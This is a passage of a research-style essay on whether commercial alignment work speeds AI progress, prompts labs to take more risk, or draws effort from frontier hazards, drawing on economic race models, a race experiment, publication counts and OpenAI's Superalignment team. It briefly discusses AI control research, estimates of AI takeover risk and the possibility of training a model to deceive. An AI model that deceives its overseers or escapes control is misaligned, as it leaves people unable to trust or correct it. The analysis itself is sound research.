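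Money still matters. Kaplan continues to regard computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Revenue from well-behaved models can pay for all of these. But the 2023 estimate that a 2–5% increase in investment speeds up AI by one or two weeks may be quite wrong for 2026, in either direction.

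AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which gives alignment work another way to speed up progress. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, and that agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the figure below 50%, because a company with more productive researchers also has a reason to buy more computing power for experiments.

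Engineers can hand a long task to a model only if it does what they asked and reports honestly on the result. Commercial alignment work could therefore speed up a lab's research before any customer pays for the model. Neither estimate separates this reliability from the model's general ability, so the size of the effect is unknown, but one of the formulas Tadepalli uses can illustrate it. In that formula, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. If better alignment made AI agents useful enough to add 10% to a lab's effective research labour, with no change in computing power, progress would be about 5% faster and the lab would finish a year's work nearly three weeks early. The 10% is invented, but even a modest improvement, repeated each year, could matter more than the effect Christiano estimates for the release of ChatGPT.

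## Whether developers respond to better safety by taking more risk

Alignment work could increase the danger from AI even if it didn't make powerful systems arrive sooner. A lab with better safety methods can make its next system safer, or it can build a more capable system and accept about as much risk as before. The second response is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made doing so less dangerous. In the best-known example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the car safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously.

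Most of the evidence on AI labs is from mathematical models. Their results differ widely, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what keeps a lab from taking more risk.

### How a lab can use up a safety gain

Suppose a lab is choosing the capability, C, of its next system. The system is worth C to the lab if it works and nothing if it causes a disaster. The chance of a disaster is C/S, where S is the level of safety knowledge, so for a given S, doubling capability doubles the risk. The lab maximizes the system's expected value, C(1 − C/S), by choosing C = S/2. If S rises from 10 to 20, the lab raises C from 5 to 10, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

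The result changes if the lab can't go beyond a capability of 5, perhaps because it has no more chips or the law forbids it. It then builds the same system at both levels of safety knowledge, so raising S from 10 to 20 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%.

Safety research can also raise risk. A company might hold back a system that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, then release it once research has cut the chance to 4%. Further research that cuts the chance from 4% to 1% then clearly reduces risk, unless the company responds with something more dangerous.

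A lab that responds in this way isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the first example, its expected gain doubles, from 2.5 to 5. The worry is that the lab keeps much of the gain while everyone shares the danger. People may also disagree about how large the danger is. One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* thought that people at labs and outside safety researchers want much the same things from AI and differ mainly on this point.

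### A model with one lab

The economist Philip Trammell published *Notes on risk compensation* in May 2024. His model is about better safety knowledge and leaves out competition entirely.

Trammell separates two ways a lab's response can undo safety work by outsiders. In crowding out, the lab does less safety work because outsiders are doing it. In risk compensation, the lab makes its systems more capable or deploys them more widely. He removes crowding out by assuming the lab does no safety work at all, so only risk compensation can undo the outsiders' work in his model. He also assumes the lab makes its choice after seeing what the outsiders have achieved. If it had already fixed its plans, their work would simply lower the risk.

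In the model, the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S), and the lab values that outcome at C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without the AI system than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or no system at all if S is below k. If k is zero, the chance of disaster is 63% at every level of safety knowledge, much as in the example above. If k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, more safety knowledge makes disaster more likely.

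The next table applies his formula with k set to 5 for illustration, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 10.

| Safety knowledge (S) | Chance of disaster, no limit | Chance of disaster, capability limited to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 39% | 39% |
| 15 | 49% | 49% |
| 30 | 57% | 28% |
| 100 | 61% | 10% |

At the lowest level of safety knowledge, the lab builds nothing because any useful system would be too dangerous. As safety knowledge improves, the lab starts to build, and the risk rises. If there is a limit to what the lab can gain by taking more risk, the risk falls again once the lab reaches that limit.

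Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight. Airlines didn't offset that gain by flying more recklessly, because a passenger gets little from a reckless flight beyond a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved.

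He also compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming, with carrots standing for capability and potatoes for survival. When carrots get cheaper, people buy more of them, but they may buy more or fewer potatoes, depending on whether they cook the two together or treat them as substitutes. Similarly, safety work can reduce how much safety a lab gives up for each gain in capability.

This holds when an improvement helps most with the more capable systems that the lab has been afraid to deploy. Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, making a medium-capability system safer without doing the same for a high-capability one that the lab is holding back. But he notes that labs already put more work into systems close to release, so outside work on those systems is more likely to displace the lab's own.

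His advice is in tension with Christiano's defence of RLHF as a step towards methods that work on much stronger systems, because those methods are also the most likely to encourage a lab to deploy stronger systems. A fix that helps only with today's chatbots has less long-term research value, but it also gives a lab less reason to take new risks, provided the lab knows that the fix won't carry over.

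If the lab doesn't know this, compensation could be worse. Trammell shows that a lab can misjudge the overall danger and still respond to a safety improvement in the same direction as a well-informed lab. This is true of a lab that always believes it has twice as much safety knowledge as it really has, although that lab will run more risk. But the response is larger when the lab overestimates how much each improvement helps. A commercial method that makes a model visibly more polite could easily cause this overestimate, because the lab and its customers see a large change that may have little to do with frontier hazards.

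### Whether labs are holding back

Better safety can lead a lab to take more risk only if the lab is currently holding back. One commenter on Trammell's post called this "meaningful restraint" and saw little of it in 2024. If companies are already going as fast as they can, better safety gives them no reason to go faster, so safety work lowers the risk. The commenter thought this might remain true until success or catastrophe.

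Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected the situation to change. He compared heroin with alcohol. Far fewer people use heroin, presumably because it is so much more dangerous. If it became as safe as alcohol, so many more people might use it that deaths from heroin would eventually exceed today's deaths from alcohol. AI could reach a similar position if a developer had a system that offered enormous benefits but was too dangerous to deploy. A modest improvement in safety could then lead the developer to deploy it.

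*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model that includes both better safety knowledge and competition. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. This happens because each company, which could have kept its performance the same and been safer, instead used the discovery to build a riskier and more capable system than its rivals'.

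In this model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety discovery unless companies are already at a performance boundary, where going further would cost too much. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at that boundary, so safety research may help most when companies are careless. If they are fairly cautious, a small discovery may achieve nothing, and only a very large one is sure to make the world safer. Modeling Cooperation adds that a discovery could also lead researchers to push the boundary outwards, and companies would then offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk.

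Trammell and Modeling Cooperation disagree about how likely safety work is to raise total risk. Trammell thinks this is typical when a lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe and safety concerns make it deploy far less than it otherwise would. In Modeling Cooperation's model, the result requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation calls it highly unlikely in practice.

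The two models differ less than they seem to, because Trammell's result also relies on improvements that work on more capable systems, and he expects added risk-taking to offset only part of the safety gain in most real cases. Under both models, developers are unlikely to cancel out the whole safety gain or more when a method stops working as systems improve, as long as they recognise where it stops working.

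*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much darker model of competition, with a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Each firm prefers a slim chance of surviving as the winner to certain ruin as a follower, so even a threat to everyone's existence doesn't restrain them. If labs race this desperately, they have hardly any restraint left for better safety methods to remove. People who expect labs to race whatever the danger therefore have little reason to fear that better safety will lead them to take more risk.

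Developers show more restraint now than they did in 2024, as Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos show. Anthropic also sells the same model to everyone as Fable, with stricter safeguards. This looks like risk compensation in its simplest form, since the safeguards let the company sell widely a model that it would otherwise offer only to approved users. Whether the total risk went up depends on how often people get around the safeguards and on whether a rival would soon have sold them something similar.

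Anthropic's delays to training and research last only weeks, so better safety methods that made the delays unnecessary would bring its next model forward by weeks at most. Risk compensation would become a larger concern if labs began to delay for years.

The commenter who doubted that there was much restraint added that, if it did appear, the main danger could come from whichever developer was least worried about the risk. Much technical safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, so it could be valuable even if compensation is strong. Trammell agreed that such research differs from work that only makes systems safer, and suggested that the concern about compensation might be a reason to keep it that way.

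### Lower danger and faster safety progress

Safety research can reduce the danger of building AI that people don't yet know how to control, or it can help people learn to control AI as it advances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes both in a model of two competing firms, where they have opposite effects on the firms' behavior.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a race. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, and a disaster ends the profits of both. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's capability rises.

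In the simplest version, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The outcome then depends on how large it is:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level at the threshold can't sustain a slower pace
- between that figure and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable
- above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and unrestrained racing isn't

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.6, firms can sustain a slower pace, because each would lose by breaking away. If a safety measure lowers the hazard to 0.4, they can no longer sustain that pace, and they race. But if safety progress also speeds up, so that g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.4 is high enough to make racing unstable.

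Faster safety progress has this effect because firms give up less growth when they slow down to match it. A firm that has to slow to 0.9 of full speed gives up little growth to avoid the danger, while one that has to slow to 0.5 gives up a lot. But if the hazard grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Commercial alignment work could have either effect. Safeguards that make an overambitious release less likely to end in disaster would lower the hazard. A research programme that produces adequate methods for each new generation of models would raise g. An improvement that raises the threshold only once would do neither. Firms that were keeping pace would move up to the new threshold and then continue as before, fully compensating for the improvement but adding no danger.

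The model assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and agree on it, which is a strong assumption given that Anthropic's own tests for dangerous capabilities have been inconclusive. Restraint also becomes harder if firms can hide their most capable models until release, because a firm that breaks away can build a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the labs could help by shortening this delay.

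*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it, and a firm that stops can't start again. Firms that can see each other's decisions stop at or before the point where the rising hazard equals the percentage that further progress adds to profit. A lower hazard would therefore tend to make them stop later.

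Better safety could raise total risk if it leads developers to go further. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of progress raises profit by the same percentage and that the hazard rises linearly from zero as firms progress. If a safety improvement halves the rate at which the hazard rises, firms go twice as far before they reach the hazard at which they stop. They face the same average hazard for twice as long, so the accumulated hazard doubles. A 39% chance of disaster would become 63%.

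Here too, the result depends on safety work lowering the hazard at high levels of capability. If it lowered the hazard only early in the race, firms would stop at the same point as before and face less danger on the way.

### How much a slower pace adds to safety work

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much danger competition adds when the labs' safety effort stays fixed. Safety knowledge accumulates in the model, but the labs don't choose how much to invest in safety, so the model can't show whether they respond to better safety by taking more risk.

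In this scenario, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. If they race, they go from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set that share for all of them at the level best for the three together, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

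These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also examines a lower risk of 25%. The comparison between policies is more informative than the risk levels. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, would lower the risk posed by racing from 75% to 53.6%. That is a large reduction, but far smaller than the one from coordinating on speed.

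Part of the reason is that the baseline assumes half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, while the other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. Five times as much computing power therefore makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If spending speeds up safety research more than this, the expected benefit is larger.

In this model, waiting is valuable because researchers keep learning. Each extra month of ordinary safety research lowers the hazard at every later stage by about 8%. If researchers learned nothing, slowing down could increase the danger, because people would be exposed to risky systems for longer. Safety research and a slowdown can therefore make each other more useful, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This complicates any argument for withholding alignment work to gain time.

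### Evidence from drivers and from a race experiment

Outside AI, studies of risk compensation have had mixed results. Trammell reports that the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins. Many studies in other fields, including some that followed up on Peltzman's work, found little or no compensation.

Trammell doesn't think those results refute the idea. He points out that people would obviously drive more carefully if seat belts were banned and steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at the driver's chest. Drivers may also take years to notice that their cars are safer, and speed limits may take years to change, so a study of only the period just after a safety measure could miss the response. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test. AI labs could respond faster than drivers, since they constantly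 measure the safety of their models and plan new ones.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to different levels of danger in a race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other and chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and a tie split the prize.

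Each Unsafe choice raised a participant's risk of a setback that would wipe out their whole payoff. The setback could happen only to participants who won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. With a 60% maximum, someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and unsafe choices were common even in the 90% group. Participants' general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either.

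Taken at face value, this is evidence against strong compensation. If people make the same choices at both levels, lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% reduces the danger they face by a third. But both levels are high, and there may be a difference that the experiment didn't detect. The researchers later added the 10% group, where the typical participant chose Unsafe more often, as we would expect if people compensate for lower risk. However, from the second round onwards, this group's differences from the others weren't statistically significant.

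The other findings came from analyses that the researchers hadn't planned in advance. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. For a participant who had played Safe in the previous round and was level in the race, a rival's recent Unsafe choice was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

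Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their results make this plausible, but every participant had a rival and the rules of the race never changed, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with less competition. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt many others, and that could make a real developer more reckless than these participants. But someone running a company for years has more to lose than a volunteer in a game of about nine rounds.

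### Whether a stronger developer is a safer one

Customers who pay for well-behaved models give a lab more money, which it can spend on speed or on safety. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris gives a reason to expect some of it to go to safety. He describes developers as trading an AI system's safety against its usefulness. In this model, outsiders can reduce risk by improving safety techniques, so that a developer gets more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or by increasing the developer's "safety budget", the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety.

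Shlegeris first considers a developer that shares the outsiders' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. If each further gain in speed matters less to this developer than the last, anything that makes it more powerful will lead it to spend more on safety. On this view, a commercial success for a careful lab lowers risk, even if the method that earned the money did not itself improve safety.

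He adds that the effect is weaker in practice, because advances spread between companies through products, hiring, conversation and hacking. A lab can't use a lead to be careful if its rivals soon have the same methods. RLHF spread to all the major labs, so any advantage it gave OpenAI was temporary.

Other models partly support Shlegeris. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the race model by Jensen and colleagues, reports that safety tends to be higher when one competitor has an overwhelming advantage and lower when competitors are evenly matched. An advantage that puts a lab far ahead could therefore increase safety, while one that only lets it catch up with the leader could reduce it.

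*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition and resources, but not better safety knowledge. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely, and the effect of extra resources depends on how many firms are competing.

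Below a critical number of competing firms, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, the extra resources may go partly to safety and make AGI less dangerous when it arrives, but above it their effect on the danger reverses.

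Commercial alignment work could plausibly change both the number of competitors and their resources. Under this model, safety could improve in a small market if well-behaved AI systems make the leading labs richer. But if the same success persuades other companies to enter, as Habryka thought ChatGPT did with Google and Microsoft, the added competition would reduce safety. Nothing in the model implies that the two effects cancel out.

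Shlegeris also says that his framework stops working when a developer adopts safety measures because regulators, staff or the public demand them. Those people may have different beliefs about what is dangerous. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may do little about the risks that concern safety researchers. A lab might likewise spend a growing safety budget on customers' complaints while spending no more on preventing loss of control.

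He thinks the future will include both kinds of situation. He also doubts that governments will simply set a maximum level of risk and let companies find the best way to stay below it. He expects companies to impose perhaps a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, which regulators would consider insane if they believed it. So if a company shows that its risk is below an official limit, he will almost certainly suspect the assessment rather than the limit. A lab that sets its own limit would have the same problem, because it would rely on an estimate that might be badly wrong.

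### When only cautious labs adopt a safety method

Safety research could also help reckless developers get ahead of cautious ones. One argument from 2026 is that only cautious labs adopt new safety methods voluntarily, so any method that slows development slows only them. The reckless labs then attract more investment and use their better models to improve the next ones, which widens their lead. By this reasoning, strong safety research combined with weak regulation would leave the most dangerous developers ahead.

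The average danger rises because the careful labs matter less. This differs from risk compensation because no lab takes more risk in response to better safety.

The weakest premise is that higher safety standards make a lab slower. They could, because safety tests use computing power, a model that fails one may need retraining, and a cautious lab may turn down profitable contracts. But Anthropic has stricter policies than many of its rivals and still makes some of the most capable models. The argument also holds only if the slowdown is large, since a small one could be indistinguishable from normal variation in the pace of research.

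The premise is especially doubtful for commercial alignment work. Even a reckless lab has a reason to adopt a method that customers will pay for, as happened with RLHF. Uneven adoption is a much more serious problem for methods that are expensive and don't help sales, and these often target frontier hazards. A cautious lab may also refuse to fall behind, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, and then no lab adopts the expensive measure.

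In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidizing safety-conscious labs doesn't reliably make the race safer if those labs are only slightly more cautious than their competitors. A rule that applies to every lab would avoid this problem, because a reckless lab could no longer gain an advantage by refusing a method that its rivals had adopted.

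## Whether commercial demand draws research away from frontier hazards

Nielsen worries that commercial safety work takes talent and money from work that no customer pays for. Others think commercial work only adds to the total, or that companies would have done it anyway.

Suppose a lab hires ten researchers to make its chatbot more reliable. If they would otherwise have studied deception in more powerful models, the lab has drawn them away from a frontier hazard. But if they would otherwise have had ordinary software jobs, it has only added to the number of people working on alignment. In either case, if the lab could easily have hired ten other people, the chatbot would have become more reliable without these researchers.

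The number of people working on frontier hazards can rise even as their share of the field falls. If a field grows from 100 people to 1,000 while the share working on those hazards falls from half to a fifth, the number working on them rises from 50 to 200.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about 20-fold in three years. MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many people trying to enter the field, a lab that hires a beginner probably takes little from other employers. Experienced researchers are scarcer, and labs have a lot to offer them. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and many researchers feel they need a company job to study the newest models. One participant in an online discussion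 guessed that more than half of the field's talent works at frontier labs.

### What the labs published from 2022 to 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024, about building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. They sorted the papers into nine approaches and found none on two newer approaches that outside researchers had begun to explore. They also judged how research on each approach would affect a company's reputation, its position with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

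| Approach | Papers | Reasons for a company to pursue it | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF and its successors) | 31 | makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive | some methods, such as debate, are years from use |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | attracts technical staff, may satisfy rules on explaining decisions | customers barely notice it, and it could bring stricter rules |
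| Robustness (behaving well on unusual inputs) | 10 | opens up uses such as surgery and driving | can reduce peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | help a company show regulators and customers that a model is safe | a failed test looks bad |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | reduces liability for serious accidents | could make AI agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | makes products more reliable | some of the work is very theoretical |
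| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods of building AI) | 2 | few | speculative, and the systems may be less capable |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | helps with privacy law and safety rules | does little for usefulness |
| Model organisms (small models built to show a dangerous trait) | 1 | few | could alarm the public and increase legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | AI agents that cooperate are more useful | blame for failures is hard to assign |
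| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | could make it possible to use such a model | suggests that the company's models have bad intentions |

The four largest approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have a business reason to pursue each of them. But the labs' research went beyond what sells. Interpretability had the second-most papers even though customers barely notice it, and the safety evaluations among the papers test for dangerous abilities such as helping to design biological weapons.

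The same researchers judged the incentives and counted the papers, which also weakens the match between the two as evidence. They left out the values of each company's staff and leaders, though they suggest that the number of interpretability papers may reflect Anthropic's particular history and values, since Anthropic wrote most of them.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would progress slowly without outside money. They expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. One reader asked why control wasn't among the approaches that needed outside help, since it had no papers and offered companies few rewards. Delaney and colleagues reasoned that companies would be more likely to take up control if outsiders showed that it worked. If so, outside research can lead companies to do more safety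 work, as well as replace work they would otherwise have done.

### Problems with the counts

The figures above come from a corrected version of the study, because faulty code had excluded some relevant papers from the original. The corrected version still gives the number of interpretability papers as 17 in one place and 19 elsewhere.

Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study. He estimated that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability output in the period. He listed three missing papers and two blog posts that he considered comparable to Anthropic updates that the data included. He also thought the study's definition of human feedback was so broad that it covered almost any paper about aligning a model after pretraining.

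Delaney replied that the missing papers didn't have the right keywords in their titles and that the company's website didn't link to them. The study let each company decide what to call a paper, and Anthropic used the word for shorter updates. Delaney left out the missing work because adding papers for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent.

With only 19 interpretability papers, a few omissions make a noticeable difference. The zero counts are also less significant than they look. DeepMind had published work on cooperation between AI systems that the search missed, and control was so new that Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that explicitly used the idea.

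Companies keep some research private, especially on robustness, where publishing a defence can help attackers. Counting papers also gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one, as Stein-Perlman pointed out. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to what three labs chose to publish up to mid-2024, but it can't show what their researchers would have done elsewhere.

### Neglect of everyday harms

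In a larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. After dividing credit for joint papers between institutions, they found that this research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

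They then searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people are using a product, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical errors and copyright violations. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these risks. Just six company papers were about behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

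Strauss and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint to Nielsen's. They blame commercial incentives, but also an "x-risk" ideology, a focus on existential risk that they say leads researchers to study speculative future dangers instead of harms to today's users.

Their data don't measure effort on frontier hazards, because the alignment category includes both making a chatbot helpful and stopping a model from seeking power. They also used an AI model to classify the papers, and their data apparently omit the final version of the InstructGPT paper, one of the most influential examples of commercial alignment work. The low share for everyday harms does suggest that commercial research isn't the same as research on whatever hurts customers, since companies have little reason to publish evidence that their product is addictive.

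### The commercial-spending equilibrium

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the clearest version of the claim that companies would do the work anyway. It assumes that a company spends on safety until another dollar spent there would bring the same commercial benefit as a dollar spent on capabilities. Safety spending pays off by protecting the company's brand and preventing harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation.

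Suppose a company would spend $100 million on monitoring its models, but a foundation pays for $20 million of equivalent work and gives the results away. The company now needs to spend only $80 million, so total spending on monitoring stays at $100 million, and the company will probably use most of the $20 million it saves to make its models more capable. The foundation would increase the total only if it paid for more than $100 million of monitoring work. If it instead spent $20 million on ways to verify an AI treaty, which no company would have funded, total safety spending would rise by the full $20 million.

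This is the crowding out that Trammell deliberately excluded from his model of risk compensation. It implies that funders should avoid research that an AI company would probably produce within a few months. The author recommends policy advocacy, treaty verification and more ambitious alignment research instead. (The same post argues separately that safety work can prevent useful warning signs.)

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) had already suggested something similar, that governments and other public-interest funders support specifically the alignment work that reduces accident or misuse risks.

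The same reasoning applies to researchers who take commercial safety jobs, since the company would otherwise have hired someone else. An exceptional researcher could even do harm if an equally good replacement would have cost the company more, because the company could spend the savings on racing faster. The author considers this harm small because safety budgets are small.

Even so, the author wants people who care about existential risk to hold these jobs. Someone who only wants good scores on visible safety measures might hide a problem instead of solving it, and could end up training a model to deceive. The equilibrium fixes how much a company spends, but not how honestly its staff do the work. Staff can also influence their colleagues or donate part of their salaries, and some companies may spend more on existential safety than commercial interest requires.

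The argument is weakest where it treats research as interchangeable with money. A new monitoring method could make each dollar spent on monitoring more valuable, so a company might spend more on it. And if outsiders produce a method three years before a company would have, having it earlier still has some value, even if the company would eventually have taken an interest.

Safety evaluations are another exception. Companies have a reason to design tests that their own models will pass, so Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists support independent evaluation work however much companies spend.

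Funders can also end up paying for commercial work unintentionally. Another essay on the forum describes how a project can begin with the danger from superintelligence, turn to today's models because they are available, and end up doing the work of a company's product team. It compares this to charities that worry about rogue self-driving cars and respond by making current cars safer, which mainly speeds their adoption. The essay gives no figures for how often this happens and acknowledges that it is hard to tell which research will matter for future systems. The sums could be large, though. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, its own main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

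### OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team

Displacement is easier to see inside a single company, where teams compete for the same chips. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the promised 20% of the company's computing power, according to six people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a secondhand account, puts the team's share at 1–2%,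 often on the oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Because OpenAI based the figure on the computing power it had in July 2023, even a generous reading would have meant a shrinking share as the company added more. If its computing power had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

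Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed further departures that year, including John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, a lead author of the InstructGPT paper. Some of this expertise stayed in the field, since Leike went on to do similar research at Anthropic.

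This is good evidence that a lab under commercial pressure can neglect research on frontier hazards after publicly promising to support it. It is weaker evidence that commercial alignment work displaced the research, because the chips could have gone to training more capable models or serving customers. However, after Leike resigned, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI, described a safety strategy that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. That is a shift towards the kind of safety work a company needs to release its next product.

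Commercial pressure can also stop research before it starts. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects people took on, because few wanted to spend months on work they might not be allowed to publish. We can't tell from a count of published papers whether a project was never started or a company did the research and kept it secret.

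### For-profit safety start-ups

Some people who worry about frontier hazards want more commercial safety work from new companies. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, argues in an essay that the field needs start-ups. It concedes that markets are terrible at pricing safety, but says start-ups can raise money that charities can't. Venture capitalists invested an estimated $190 billion in AI in 2025, and one AI start-up raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety funders give away in a year.

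The essay also argues that sales are a useful test, because a company soon learns if nobody wants its product, while a charity can work on the wrong problem for years if it keeps persuading donors. It adds that companies can build safety checks into the many services between a frontier model and its users, much as payment firms check for fraud at several points between a shop and a bank. BlueDot Impact suggests selling interpretability and evaluation tools to the labs, and content screening and misuse monitoring to companies that build on the labs' models.

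An earlier proposal, *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, predicted that businesses would spend perhaps 5–9% of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. It acknowledged that many start-ups would have to begin with short-term safety concerns, but suggested that this would position them well to deal with long-term risks later.

Critics doubt that companies will move from commercial work to frontier hazards. On LessWrong, a commenter with long experience of charities argued that most new ones achieve nothing and that businesses improve faster because customers give them quick feedback. The post's author replied that customers can tell a company whether it has solved their immediate problem, but not whether it has made a catastrophe less likely. A start-up could therefore become very good at selling something that has no effect on frontier hazards. The author advises founders to try a charity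 first, because donors usually at least want to improve the world, and to start a company if the few large funders turn them down.

Another critic said that safety companies have a very bad record of keeping to their original purpose. One of the essay's defenders agreed that Anthropic began as a safety company and now clearly accelerates frontier AI development, but pointed out that it had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The defender thought there were too few other examples to establish a pattern.

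*Don't default to nonprofit* favours companies in many cases but states their main limit, which is that a business gets paid only for excludable goods (those it can withhold from people who don't pay) and only by users who can afford them. Misuse monitoring for a bank meets both conditions, but a lower chance of human extinction meets neither, since a company can't withhold it from people who don't pay.

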